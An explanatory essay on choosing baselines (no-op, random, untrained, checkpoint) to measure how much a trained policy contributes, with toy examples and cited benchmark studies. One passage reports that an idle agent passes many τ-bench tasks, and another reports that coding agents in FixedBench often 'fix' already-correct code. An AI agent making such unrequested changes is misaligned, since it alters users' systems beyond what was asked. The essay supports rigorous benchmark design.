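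Choosing setting 9 requires knowledge of the room, even though it looks as simple as any other setting. Somebody has to try the settings or work out the answer from the outdoor temperature and the rate of heat loss. Picking one of 18 equally likely options takes log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits of information. The same figure applies to Atari games, which also have 18 joystick actions in the full set. The choice takes less information if several actions are equally good. If nine of the 18 settings worked, picking one of them would take only 1 bit.

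The same number limits how much the search can improve the score. Convergence scores are never negative, so the best of 18 scores cannot exceed their sum, which is 18 times their average. The log ratio of the best score to the average score is therefore at most log₂ 18. The room reaches this limit because only one setting works. For the ball, N scores 0.6 while L and R score 0, so the average is 0.2 and the log ratio is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the limit for three actions.

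The no-op policy and the best constant action are the same policy for the ball, but the analyst chooses the first for what the action does physically and the second for how well it scored. If the slopes changed, the no-op policy would still be N, while the best constant action might become L or R.

Picking the best constant action from noisy results also makes that action look better than it is. Suppose each of 18 constant actions has a true success rate of 0.5, and the analyst tries each one 25 times. The highest of the 18 observed rates will be about 0.68 on average. Subtracting 0.68 instead of 0.5 from the trained policy's success rate would understate the policy's credit by 0.18. To avoid this, the analyst can choose the action on one set of runs and score it on another.

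The best constant action is a good baseline for checking whether a policy does more than any single action could. A trained policy that has collapsed into repeating one action can't beat it. But only matching the baseline doesn't mean training contributed nothing, since training may also have had to find that action.

### An idle agent in customer service

Researchers have also used the no-op policy to test benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated airline or shop customers. It follows written rules and can look up and change records in a database. The grader checks the database at the end and, for some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies.

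Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returns immediately without doing anything. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35 percent of the airline tasks, 3 percentage points fewer than the idle agent. Zhu's slides on the same work, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, list 35 percent for a different model, o3-mini-high.

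The idle agent passed because some requests are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to cancel and refund a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never responds also leaves it unchanged, and this task requires no text that would distinguish the two agents.

*STAGE-Claw* (2026), a more recent benchmark, gives each task a starting state and a set of acceptable final states, and the agent succeeds if it ends in that set. If only the agent can change the state, an idle agent succeeds exactly when the starting state is already acceptable. When there is no required text to check, the no-op policy's score is therefore the share of tasks that start in an acceptable state. For the airline, that share was 19 out of 50. A benchmark can reduce this share to zero by requiring a change in every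 task, but then it can't test whether agents refuse when they should.

The idle agent also benefits from reliability tests. One common measure, pass^k, counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. An agent whose behaviour varies between attempts scores lower as k grows. The idle agent does the same thing every time, so it scores 38 percent for any k.

A credit of −3 points doesn't mean that the GPT-4o agent was useless. An agent that passes 17 of the 50 airline tasks has a credit of −4 points, whichever tasks it passes. All 17 could be among the 31 tasks that the idle agent fails, which would show that it can complete real requests, or all 17 could be among the 19 where doing nothing is enough. Reporting the two groups separately is more useful, because passes in the first group show what the agent can accomplish, and failures in the second show how often it changes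 a database that it should leave alone.

### What changed after the finding

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which asks developers to report how trivial agents perform, including one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, got credit for this, because it included the results of a search engine. The check can be simple, as in their sample report for BIRD, a test of writing database queries, where an agent that does nothing scores 0 percent. The checklist also led to repairs to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but not to τ-bench.

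A later revision of the airline tasks, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps 26 of the original 50. It drops tasks with problems such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and travel dates in the past. The listed reasons for removal do not include being passable by doing nothing, and the leaderboard has no score for an idle agent. From the counts alone, the remaining tasks could include anywhere from none to all 19 of those the idle agent passed, so its score on the revision could be anywhere from 0 to 73 percent.

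The agents on this leaderboard score between 32.1 and 83.1 percent. The best of them must have completed some tasks that require a change, because an idle agent couldn't score as high as 83.1 percent even in the most favourable case. We can't tell from the total score alone whether an agent at 59.2 percent completed any such tasks.

Two benchmarks from 2026 include tasks that directly test whether an agent does nothing when that is correct. FixedBench gives coding agents reports of bugs that have already been fixed, so the correct response is an empty patch. According to the blog post *Coding Agents Are “Fixing” Correct Code* (2026), every major coding agent failed more than a third of the time, and some failed nearly two-thirds. An agent that always submits an empty patch would pass every task, so the real agents score about 33 to 67 points below that baseline. This gap measures their tendency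 to make unnecessary changes and doesn't measure their ability to fix bugs.

*SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that wait for an event and then respond to it. In 20 of its tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still working or watching when the simulation ends. An agent that quits at the start fails, even though it changes nothing. So does an agent that waits until just before the end and then acts as if the event had occurred.

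### Refusing and failing to respond

A grader that checks only the final state of the database can't distinguish an agent that deliberately leaves it alone from one that does nothing, because it must give identical states the same result. Zhu's slides label the agent that looks up the ticket and refuses a "true success" and the idle agent a "false success", but both leave the database in the same state. Giving the first agent no credit may seem unfair, since leaving the database alone can be the right decision, but this grader can't credit it without also crediting the idle agent.

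The ball has the same problem. When it starts in cell 2, both policies play N, the trained policy because N is its action for that cell and the no-op policy because it always plays N. Only starts on the ledge distinguish the two policies, so testing more starting cells helps. For agents, more varied tasks help in the same way.

Suppose a benchmark pairs every forbidden refund with a permitted one, and the two requests look identical until the agent looks up the ticket. An agent that never looks must issue a refund with the same probability r in both cases. It handles the permitted request correctly with probability r and the forbidden one with probability 1 − r, so its average score is

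(r + (1 − r)) / 2 = 1/2

This holds whether the agent always refunds, never refunds, or chooses at random. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, and the agent decides each case independently, the agent scores r(1 − r), which is at most 1/4 and is zero if it always does the same thing. An agent that checks every ticket and follows the policy scores 1 on either measure.

Another way to separate the two is to record more than the database. A grader that requires a refusal message would fail the silent agent but pass an agent that refuses every request without checking. A grader that requires a ticket lookup would fail both. *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the project's web page by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, recommends process-based measures like these alongside outcome measures. However, a grader with a fixed list of required steps may fail an agent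 that reached the right decision another way.

Paired tasks avoid that danger, but they can't show why an agent did nothing in a particular run. If the grader checks only the database, an agent that looks up every ticket and then crashes whenever the ticket is non-refundable would pass both halves of every pair, even though it would leave every customer with a forbidden request waiting for an answer. If the answer matters, the target has to require both a correct database and a reply to the customer.

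## Acting at random

The random policy can take the same actions as the trained policy but chooses among them without regard to the target. Its score measures how much convergence comes from activity alone, so the convergence the trained policy adds beyond that score should reflect how it selects actions.

Acting at random can do worse or better than doing nothing. In the five-cell row it does worse, scoring 1/3 against the no-op policy's 0.6, because it keeps knocking the ball out of cell 2. It does better in the room on the winter day. Flipping a coin every minute to decide whether the heater runs gives half power on average, so the room stays around 19.5 °C and spends about 39 percent of its time between 19.5 and 20.5 °C. With the heater off, the room cools to 8 °C and scores 0. Doing nothing can also be better in Atari games. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) reported in *The Arcade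 Learning Environment* that taking no action gave the best result in Tennis, because a player who refuses to play loses no points.

A random baseline describes what would happen without the trained policy only if something else would otherwise choose actions at random. Calling the baseline "uniformly random" also doesn't fully specify it.

### A second button for doing nothing

Suppose somebody adds a fourth button to the five-cell row that works exactly like N. The slopes and the trained policy stay the same. The random policy now plays L and R a quarter of the time each and does nothing half the time. Once the ball has left the ledges, it is in cell 2 whenever the latest button pressed was one of the two that do nothing. The random score rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the trained policy's credit falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

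Other sets of buttons give other results:

| Buttons | Random policy's score | Trained policy's credit |
|---|---|---|
| L, N, R | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| L, N, N, R | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L, L, N, R | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Two of each | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| L, 98 copies of N, R | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The credit against the no-op policy is 0.4 in every row. Duplicates matter only when some actions have more copies than others, so having two of each button changes nothing. With 98 copies of N, the random policy is the same as the no-op policy with a 1 percent chance of each push, so both score 0.98.

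The result for the room is more sensitive to the set of available actions. If the heater has two "off" buttons and one "on" button, random presses run it a third of the time. The average temperature drops to 15.7 °C, the room almost never reaches the target, and the convergence credited to the thermostat rises from 0.61 to nearly 1.

Atari games have duplicates of this kind. The joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, which makes 18 actions, but Bellemare and colleagues noted that few games distinguish all 18 at every step. In Beam Rider, pulling the joystick down does nothing. If that also holds for the diagonals, a policy that chooses uniformly among the 18 actions pushes up a third of the time, while one that chooses among the 12 distinct actions pushes up half the time. Their software lists a minimal set of actions for each game, though their own results don't use it.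 Two experimenters could report a "uniform random" baseline for the same game and have run different policies. The choice of action set affects published results because Atari researchers often scale an agent's score by the random policy's score.

Duplicate actions can also impair training. In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) built a maze of four rooms with the start at the bottom right and the goal at the top left, and listed the action "Right" n times. They trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. As n grew, the agents stopped reaching the goal. With 35 copies, an agent that chooses uniformly among the listed actions goes right 92 percent of the time and left less than 3 percent.

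### How often the policy draws

A random policy also needs a clock. Consider a push of +1 or −1 newton, with equal probability, that acts on an object for a total time T. If the policy redraws the push n times at equal intervals, each draw contributes an impulse of +T/n or −T/n. The variance of one contribution is T²/n², and the n independent contributions add up to a variance of T²/n. The total impulse therefore has a standard deviation of

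T/√n

If a 1 kg object is pushed for one second, a single random draw changes its speed by 1 metre per second. With 100 draws in that second, the typical change is 0.1 metres per second, and with 10,000 it is 0.01. Each push is as strong as before, but the pushes mostly cancel, so choosing a new random push very often has almost the same effect as not pushing.

A random policy's chance of success can depend on the time between its choices. In an example from *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods*, an agent moves left or right at speed 1 for 2 seconds and succeeds if it finishes at least 1 unit from where it started. Park, Kim and Kim (2021) prove that a random agent's chance of success goes to zero as the time between choices shrinks. From the binomial distribution, the chance is 29 percent with 8 choices, 4 percent with 20, and less than one in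 a million with 100.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) proved in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that, as the time step shrinks, a system under random actions moves as if it were under their average effect. Fast random actions therefore cancel out only when their average effect is zero. For the heater, the average is half power. A policy that redraws its action every second keeps the room near 19.5 °C, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 degrees, and is hard to distinguish from a constant half-power setting. The standard deviation rises to 0.8 degrees when the policy redraws every minute and to nearly 6 degrees when it redraws every hour, at which point the room passes through the target only briefly.

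*Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Ouyang and Zhang, 2025) extends the result to environments with their own noise and shows that, for sufficiently smooth systems, the error is at most proportional to the time step. In these environments, the average effect of the actions can differ from the effect of the average action. For example, suppose an action sets the standard deviation of the environment's noise to 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average action sets it to 1, but rapid switching produces a standard deviation of √2, because the variances, 0 and 4, average to 2.

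How often the random policy redraws its action matters less where earlier actions have no lasting effect. In the middle of the sloped row, the latest action alone decides where the ball lands, so the random policy scores 1/3 whether it redraws at every step or holds each draw for 100 steps. On the flat row, where pushes accumulate, the policy scores 0.2 if it redraws at every step. If it holds each draw for 100 steps, the ball travels from one end to the other, spending only one step in cell 2 on the way, and the score drops to 1/300.

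Standard simulations use different time steps. Park and colleagues list defaults from 0.008 seconds for a hopping robot to 0.05 seconds for a double pendulum. By the formula above, the same random push gives a typical impulse over one second that is 2.5 times larger at the longer time step. The baseline and the trained policy may also act at different rates within one experiment. In the Atari study, the random policy drew a new action on every frame, 60 times a second, while the learning agents acted 12 times a second.

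### What the clock does to robots and trained agents

López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated robot arm with noise alone and measured how far it moved when the noise was white (independent from step to step), pink (moderately correlated over time) or red (strongly correlated). All three kinds had the same distribution at each step. Over 100 episodes of 50 steps each, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. A methods section could describe any of the three as "random actions", but they would probably score very differently on a target half a metre away.

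They then trained agents with these and other noise patterns, in 6,000 runs over four tasks. The noise affected only how the agents explored, and the finished policies acted without it. Correlated noise sped up learning on the simplest task, moving the gripper to a target position, but had mixed or negligible effects on the other three. None of the patterns gave a significantly higher final success rate than white noise. The type of noise greatly changed how a random policy moved but had little effect on how well a trained policy performed, so a credit calculated from such an experiment would change mainly because of the baseline.

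Strongly correlated noise doesn't always make a random policy more successful. López and Cruz suggest that it can keep a gripper open or closed for long periods, which makes grasping hard to discover.

Agents trained at very short time steps often do badly, but this is weaker evidence about random action. Park and colleagues trained agents with two widely used methods, PPO and TRPO, at time steps from 0.0005 to 0.05 seconds, and performance deteriorated at the shorter steps. Limited exploration is one likely cause, but another is that the estimates these methods learn from become much noisier as the number of decisions grows. PPO still performed poorly after they scaled its learning rate to suit the shorter step, and they attribute this only "possibly" to exploration.

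### Range and units

When actions are continuous, somebody has to choose their limits. Take a marble in a bowl that loses a tenth of its distance from the bottom at each step and then moves by whatever push the policy applies:

x(k+1) = 0.9 · x(k) + a(k)

The target is anywhere within 1 cm of the bottom, and the random policy draws a(k) uniformly between −c and c. With c = 0.1 cm, the range the marble settles into is never wider than the target, so the random policy scores 1. With c = 1 cm it scores about 0.54, and with c = 10 cm about 0.06. A trained policy that leaves the marble at the bottom scores 1 in every case, so its credit against the random policy is 0, about 0.46 and about 0.94 respectively. The no-op policy also scores 1, so the trained policy's credit against it is always 0. Widening the permitted range of actions can therefore make a policy that does nothing look highly skilled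 when it is compared with random action.

A uniform random policy's behavior also depends on which physical quantity the action represents. A drone's thrust is roughly proportional to the square of its rotor speed. Suppose a 1 kg drone, which needs 9.8 newtons to hover, has a maximum thrust of 24 newtons, and the policy draws uniformly over the full range from rotors stopped to full power. If the action is thrust, the draws average 12 newtons and the drone tends to climb. If the action is rotor speed, they average a third of the maximum thrust, or 8 newtons, and the drone tends to sink.

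A robot's joint behaves similarly. For a single rigid joint without friction, a uniform draw of torque gives a uniform draw of acceleration, but gravity shifts the range and a heavier load narrows it. Static friction also changes the shape of the distribution. If the joint doesn't move until the torque exceeds 0.5 newton-metres in either direction, half of all draws between −1 and 1 leave a resting joint where it is. Uniform torque doesn't make all positions equally likely either, because position depends on the accumulated effect of many draws, which tends to cluster around the middle unless the joint hits its limits. Drawing the commanded position uniformly spreads the commands evenly over the joint's whole range, and the built-in controller then follows them as closely as it can.

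### Is maximum entropy neutral?

One defence of the uniform policy is that it assumes the least. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a distribution, and the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over a fixed list of actions. Any other choice would favour some actions, and the analyst would have to explain why.

This argument justifies equal probabilities for a given list of actions, but it doesn't determine what belongs on the list. With buttons L, N and R, maximum entropy gives the do-nothing action a probability of 1/3. Adding a second N button raises that probability to 1/2, even though the ball and the slope are the same.

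Baram and colleagues propose maximising the entropy of the next state, which treats actions with the same result as one action. Similarly, the search program by Bellemare and colleagues kept only one of any set of actions that led to identical game states. This solves the duplicate-button problem for the row, since a uniform draw among the distinct next cells scores 1/3 with or without the extra button. But it makes the baseline depend on how the analyst describes the state. If a lamp shows which do-nothing button was pressed last, the two buttons lead to different states and the score goes back to 1/2, although the lamp has no effect on the ball. The baseline must also depend on the current state, since L and N have the same result on the left ledge but different results in cell 2.

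How often the policy draws an action is a deeper problem. A uniform choice among three actions has 1.58 bits of entropy, so one draw a second produces about 5,700 bits in an hour and ten draws a second produce about 57,000. If more entropy is better, the policy should draw as fast as possible, because the total has no maximum. But faster draws make the resulting motion more predictable, until it matches the motion under a steady average push.

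With continuous actions, entropy depends on the units. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has log₂ w bits, so expressing the same torque in thousandths of a newton-metre instead of newton-metres adds about 10 bits. The uniform distribution has the most entropy for a given range and the normal distribution has the most for a given variance, so the analyst has to choose whether to fix the range or the variance. Designers of learning methods treat such quantities as settings. *FlashSAC* (2026), for example, derives its entropy target from a chosen standard deviation for the actions.

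A maximum-entropy policy is therefore neutral only relative to a chosen action space and time step. That can be good enough when everyone uses the same fixed interface to a game or robot, and the convergence credited to different policies on that interface remains comparable. It does not justify treating the random policy's score as the natural zero for a system, or comparing credits between two systems whose interfaces came from different designers.

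### Making a random baseline reproducible

"Random actions" can describe many policies, so an experimenter has to report enough for someone else to run the same one. For discrete actions, this means listing every action, including duplicates, with its probability. For continuous actions, it means giving the distribution, the limits, the units, how draws outside the limits are handled, and whether each draw sets a torque, a speed or a position. If there are several motors, the experimenter should also state whether their draws are independent.

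The report should state how often the random policy draws an action, how long it holds each one, whether successive draws are correlated and whether the trained policy acts at the same rate. Times should be in seconds as well as steps, because shortening the time step later changes the baseline unless the holding time stays fixed in seconds. The report should also make clear that the policy draws new actions throughout the run, since drawing a whole policy once and keeping it is a different baseline.

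Run length matters because a random policy can take a while to reach its long-run behaviour. In the five-cell row with three buttons, the chance of finding the ball in cell 2 is 0.2 after one step and 0.33 after ten, because balls that start on a ledge need time to leave it. The number of runs also matters, because an estimate from 100 independent runs, each checked once at a late step, has a standard error of about 0.05. The trained policy's credit of 0.667 could therefore easily come out as 0.62 or 0.71. A full description of the baseline also includes the starting states and random seeds.

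An experimenter with no strong reason for choosing a particular clock or range can also run the baseline at several. If the marble's credit is 0 at one range and 0.94 at another, readers need both numbers.

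## The same network before training, or at an earlier checkpoint

The untrained policy is the same network as the trained policy with different weights, so it has the same architecture, action list, limits and time step. It also processes observations and converts outputs into actions in the same way. Its convergence score therefore includes everything that the environment and the designer's choices achieve without training, and the difference between its score and the trained policy's score is the effect of training.

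A designer's choices can raise a network's score before any training. Suppose a tiny network controls the heater on the winter day. It multiplies its input by a weight w, adds an offset b that starts at zero, and turns the heater on when the result is positive. If the input is the temperature in °C, which is always positive in this room, the untrained network either always heats or never heats, depending on the sign of w. The room ends at 31 °C or 8 °C, and the score is 0 either way. Now suppose the designer subtracts 20 from the temperature before passing it to the network. Every untrained network with a negative w then heats below 20 °C and stops at 20 °C, exactly like the thermostat. If half of all initial weights are negative, the mean untrained score is 0.5. Training can produce a working thermostat with either input, but its credit is 1 with the first and 0.5 with the second, because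 the designer's subtraction had already produced the other 0.5. The random policy's score doesn't reveal this difference, since that policy ignores its input.

Wentworth listed the outputs of "a randomly initialized net" as one possible reference for counting bits of optimization. That could mean the network's own initial weights or a fresh random draw. The first measures what training changed in one run, and the second compares the result with a typical starting point. If the thermostat network started with a negative w, its credit is 0 by the first method and 0.5 by the second. The two methods agree when averaged over many training runs with independent initial weights.

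### A policy drawn once and kept

An untrained network that always takes its most probable action responds to a given observation the same way every time. In the five-cell row, if it plays N on the left ledge, the ball stays there forever. The random policy draws a new action at each step, so it eventually pushes the ball off either ledge. This difference is the main reason the untrained mean, 286/1215 or about 0.235, is lower than the random policy's 1/3.

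To derive the mean, treat all 243 deterministic policies as equally likely. In cells 1, 2 and 3, the actions L, N and R lead to cells 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the policy assigns each middle cell a random successor and keeps it. A ball that starts in cell 2 can return there in three ways:

- The policy plays N at cell 2, with probability 1/3, and the ball spends all its time there.
- The ball alternates between cell 2 and one neighbour, with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and spends half its time in cell 2.
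- The ball cycles through all three middle cells, with probability 2/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/27, and spends a third of its time in cell 2.

Otherwise it never comes back. The expected fraction of time in cell 2 is therefore

1/3 + 1/9 + 2/81 = 38/81

The three middle cells are interchangeable here, so a ball that starts in cell 1 spends an expected 38/81 of its time in cell 1. The remaining 43/81 divides equally between the other two cells, which gives 43/162 for cell 2. The same holds for a start in cell 3. From a ledge, the ball gets away only if the policy plays the inward push, with probability 1/3, and then it behaves like a ball that started in the neighbouring cell. That gives 43/486. The average over the five starting cells is

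(38/81 + 2 × 43/162 + 2 × 43/486) / 5 = (1 + 43/243) / 5 = 286/1215

The values for the three middle starts add up to exactly 1, so they average 1/3, as under the random policy. The whole shortfall comes from the ledges, where the average is 0.088. Most of it is due to the two-thirds of policies that never leave a given ledge. The rest occurs because a ball that does leave lands first in a side cell, where a fixed policy may keep it.

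The mean also doesn't show how widely the scores vary. The random policy has one long-run score, but the 243 fixed policies have scores ranging from 0 to 1, with a median of 0.2. Ninety of them score 0.

### How rare a good untrained policy is

Since untrained policies vary so much, an analyst can find the fraction q of them that do at least as well as the trained one. The rarity of the trained policy's score is then −log₂ q bits. For the trained policy in the five-cell row, this is 6.34 bits, the same result that Yudkowsky's suggestion about rating plans gave earlier.

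| Policy | Score | Untrained policies that do at least as well | Rarity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | 3 of 243 | 6.34 |
| Frozen checkpoint | 0.8 | 15 of 243 | 4.02 |
| No-op | 0.6 | 33 of 243 | 2.88 |
| Constant L | 0 | 243 of 243 | 0 |

Rarity and subtraction weight the same improvements differently. Raising the score from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 1.14 bits of rarity, while raising it from 0.8 to 1 adds 2.32 bits, even though both steps add 0.2 to the score.

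Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, measured how well untrained networks perform on five standard control tasks. They tested networks with no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, and two hidden layers of four units each. For each architecture, they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a standard normal distribution and ran each network for 20 episodes without changing its weights. They credit a 2001 work by Schmidhuber and colleagues with using random weight guessing to show that some popular tests of sequence learning were trivial.

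On the pole-balancing task CartPole, more than 3 percent of the networks with no hidden layer averaged above 195 points out of 200, which counts as solving it. The rarity of a solution is therefore at most about 5.1 bits, and somebody who draws 100 such networks has at least a 95 percent chance of finding one. The other tasks were harder. Here are the best averages that any of the networks achieved, next to the score that counts as solved (higher is better throughout):

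| Task | Solved score | Best untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −72.8 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 |

Subtracting an untrained baseline may still leave a large credit for a trained policy that balances the pole, since most untrained networks drop it quickly. But a result on CartPole is poor evidence that a training method can find rare policies. Oller and colleagues concluded that CartPole is probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated methods.

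*Policy Information Capacity* (2021) quantified this kind of analysis and extended it to more complex simulated robots. It measures the mutual information between a random network's weights and its total reward, which is high when the weights largely determine the reward. The value can be high even when every network fails, for example if they fail to different but predictable degrees. A high value therefore doesn't prove that a task is easy, although supporters of the measure treat it as a sign of an easy task.

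Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, tested the measure on simulated arms that had to reach a target. A two-joint arm is harder to control than a one-joint arm, but with 10,000 random networks the measure rated the two-joint arm as easier. A related measure, which uses the probability of optimal behaviour, rated tasks that reward only success as easier than tasks that also reward getting closer. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect the cause is random guessing, which works badly when good weights are rare. Statistics of untrained networks may therefore give little information about how hard a policy is to train.

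Direct counting also becomes impractical as policies get rarer. A policy with 6.34 bits of rarity turns up about once in 81 draws, but one with 30 bits turns up about once in a billion. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) avoids direct counting by estimating the chance that randomly drawn weights land in a region around the trained network where behaviour stays similar. The estimate fell as training went on, and it was lower for networks that overfit than for networks that generalised well. A network can thus be rare because it is bad in an unusual way, which is why the table above counts every policy with at least a given score instead of policies that behave alike.

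### Initial weights, seeds and the choice of action

Treating all 243 policies as equally likely is a simplification that may not hold for a real network. Suppose the ball's network has no hidden layer and no offsets, receives the cell number from 0 to 4, and gives each action a value equal to a weight times that number. One action then has the highest value in all of cells 1 to 4. In cell 0 all three values are zero, and if the software breaks ties in favour of the first action listed, the network plays L. Only three policies are possible. The one that plays N in cells 1 to 4 scores 0.6 and the other two score 0, so the mean is 0.2. Training could never get this network to score 1, because it can never push the ball off the left ledge.

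Offsets had a large effect in the experiments by Oller and colleagues, though in the opposite direction. Without offsets, a network needed an average score of between −144 and −149 on MountainCar, depending on the architecture, to be in the top 0.1 percent. With randomly drawn offsets, this threshold fell to −200, the lowest possible score. Whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution made hardly any difference. However, these networks were tiny, and their weights were orders of magnitude larger than the usual initial weights in deep learning. A standard initialisation scheme would have given a different baseline.

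The baseline score also depends on how the network's outputs become actions. Many policy networks output a probability for each action, and an analyst can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. Just after initialisation, the probabilities may be nearly equal, such as 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Sampling from them gives almost the same behaviour as the random policy, with a score of about 1/3. Always taking the most probable action gives a fixed rule, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.01, and the mean score falls to 0.235 if all such rules are equally likely. The trained policy's credit would be about 0.667 with sampling and 0.765 with the most probable action. An analyst who used one method for the untrained network and the other for the trained network would count this difference as an effect of training.

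A single seed is rarely enough to estimate the mean untrained score. The scores of the 243 fixed policies have a standard deviation of 0.24, so the standard error of the mean is 0.08 for ten random draws and 0.02 for 100. A report can give both the mean untrained score and the score of the run's own starting weights.

### Credit for one stretch of training

A frozen checkpoint moves the starting line from the initial weights to some later point. Let π₀ be the untrained policy, π₁, π₂ and so on the successive checkpoints, and πₙ the trained policy. If the analyst scores all of them in the same way, the credits for the stretches between them add up to the credit for the whole of training:

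[C(π₁) − C(π₀)] + … + [C(πₙ) − C(πₙ₋₁)] = C(πₙ) − C(π₀)

When the gains between successive checkpoints are summed, each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In the five-cell example, the untrained mean is 0.235 and the checkpoint scores 0.8. The gain is 0.565 from the untrained network to the checkpoint and 0.2 from the checkpoint to the end of training, for a total of 0.765. Log ratios also add up, as long as no score is zero. KL divergence doesn't add up. Calculated only over hits and misses, it is 1.02 bits for the first period and 0.32 for the second, which sum to 1.34, but 2.09 for the whole of training.

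The sum is fixed, but each stretch's share depends on what the policy had already learned. Suppose a network starts out playing L everywhere and has to learn two things: to play N in the middle cells and to play R on the left ledge. The final policy is the same whichever it learns first. If it learns about the middle cells first, its score rises from 0 to 0.8, and learning about the ledge adds 0.2. If it learns about the ledge first, its score stays at 0, because the ball leaves the ledge but then gets stuck in cell 1, and learning about the middle cells later adds the full 1.

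The credit also depends heavily on how early the checkpoint is. Suppose a policy reaches a score of 1 halfway through training. Its credit is 0 against any later checkpoint that also scores 1, even though the first half of training may have produced all of its convergence. A late checkpoint is useful for deciding whether further training was worthwhile, or for detecting that training has made the policy worse. It can't show how much training contributed overall, and readers can't easily interpret a credit against "an earlier checkpoint" without knowing how early it was.

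### When other learners have changed too

Swapping in an old checkpoint is harder when the environment contains other learners, because they have changed as well. Suppose a helper in the five-cell row can push the ball one cell inwards from a ledge. Early in training, the helper does nothing and the policy plays N everywhere. By the end, the helper and the policy have each learned to push the ball off both ledges.

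| Policy | With the early helper | With the late helper |
|---|---|---|
| Early (always N) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Late (trained) | 1 | 1 |

The late pair scores 0.4 more than the early pair, but the two policies ran in different environments. With the early helper in both loops, the trained policy's credit is 0.4. With the late helper in both, the credit is 0, since the late helper would have rescued the ball anyway. Each figure is correct for its own environment. To measure what the policy adds now, an analyst should freeze the other learners in their current state and replace only the policy.

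Opponents can hide a policy's progress, just as helpers can exaggerate it. Suppose two players learn a game together and each wins half the games throughout training. Evaluating each checkpoint against the opponent from the same point in training gives a credit of 0 for every stretch of training, but the latest policy might win 90 percent of its games against a frozen early opponent. Freezing the opponent also keeps the environment from changing during the evaluation, because the opponent can't adapt.

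### Where a language model starts

A language model with random weights produces meaningless text and would fail nearly any task, so a trained model compared with it would get credit for almost its entire score. Researchers instead usually compare a trained language-model agent with the pretrained model, an earlier checkpoint that has already learned from a vast amount of text.

For example, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers added 29.1 percentage points. If a randomly initialised copy would solve none of the problems, pretraining accounts for 49.4 points of the final score and reinforcement learning for 29.1.

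The split also depends on the prompt. Shao and colleagues found that this model's starting score was very sensitive to the prompt, and that even an irrelevant one could sometimes raise it considerably. If a better prompt raised the starting score to 60 percent and left the final score unchanged, the gain credited to reinforcement learning would drop to 18.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official figures and standardised evaluations, and found discrepancies. They argue that a model whose reasoning has improved through training should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which are easy to add.

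In spring 2024, an independent researcher measured how strongly reinforcement learning makes a model control what comes next, using much smaller models, transformers with 18,000 to 402,000 parameters. Each first learned to predict the next number in a sequence that was about 98 percent predictable. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote every second number, and the rule behind the sequence produced the number after it. If that number fell in a target set, training reinforced the model's choice. The researcher tried three target sets of different sizes. All the models did better than chance, and larger ones did better.

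The measurement compared the entropy of the resulting number when the model responded to the sequence with its entropy when the model's outputs no longer depended on that sequence. The researcher averaged ten repetitions with 200 sequences each. The drop in entropy should follow from the model's success rate p and the chance rate s, if the model has no preference among the successful outcomes or among the failures:

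p · ln(p/s) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − s))

The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Most of the models came close to this prediction, though some fell below it, partly because of measurement error. Much larger drops in entropy showed that a model had narrowed its outputs more than the task required. For instance, if six of eight outcomes count as success and a model succeeds 85 percent of the time, the formula gives 0.03 nats. If the model produces only two of the eight outcomes, in the ratio 85 to 15, its entropy falls by 1.66 nats. Models trained on one target set and scored on another often did well, sometimes better than models trained for the task, but they could be identified by this excess drop in entropy.

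This comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because it uses the trained weights on both sides. The researcher noted that it misses biases that training builds into the outputs. If reinforcement learning trained a model to always write the same helpful number, the outputs would not depend on the sequence, and the measured drop would be zero. Comparing with the pretrained checkpoint would reveal the improvement, because that checkpoint would not yet favour the number. The sequence also got a positive value with no model involved, because it is fairly predictable.

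### Training on random rewards

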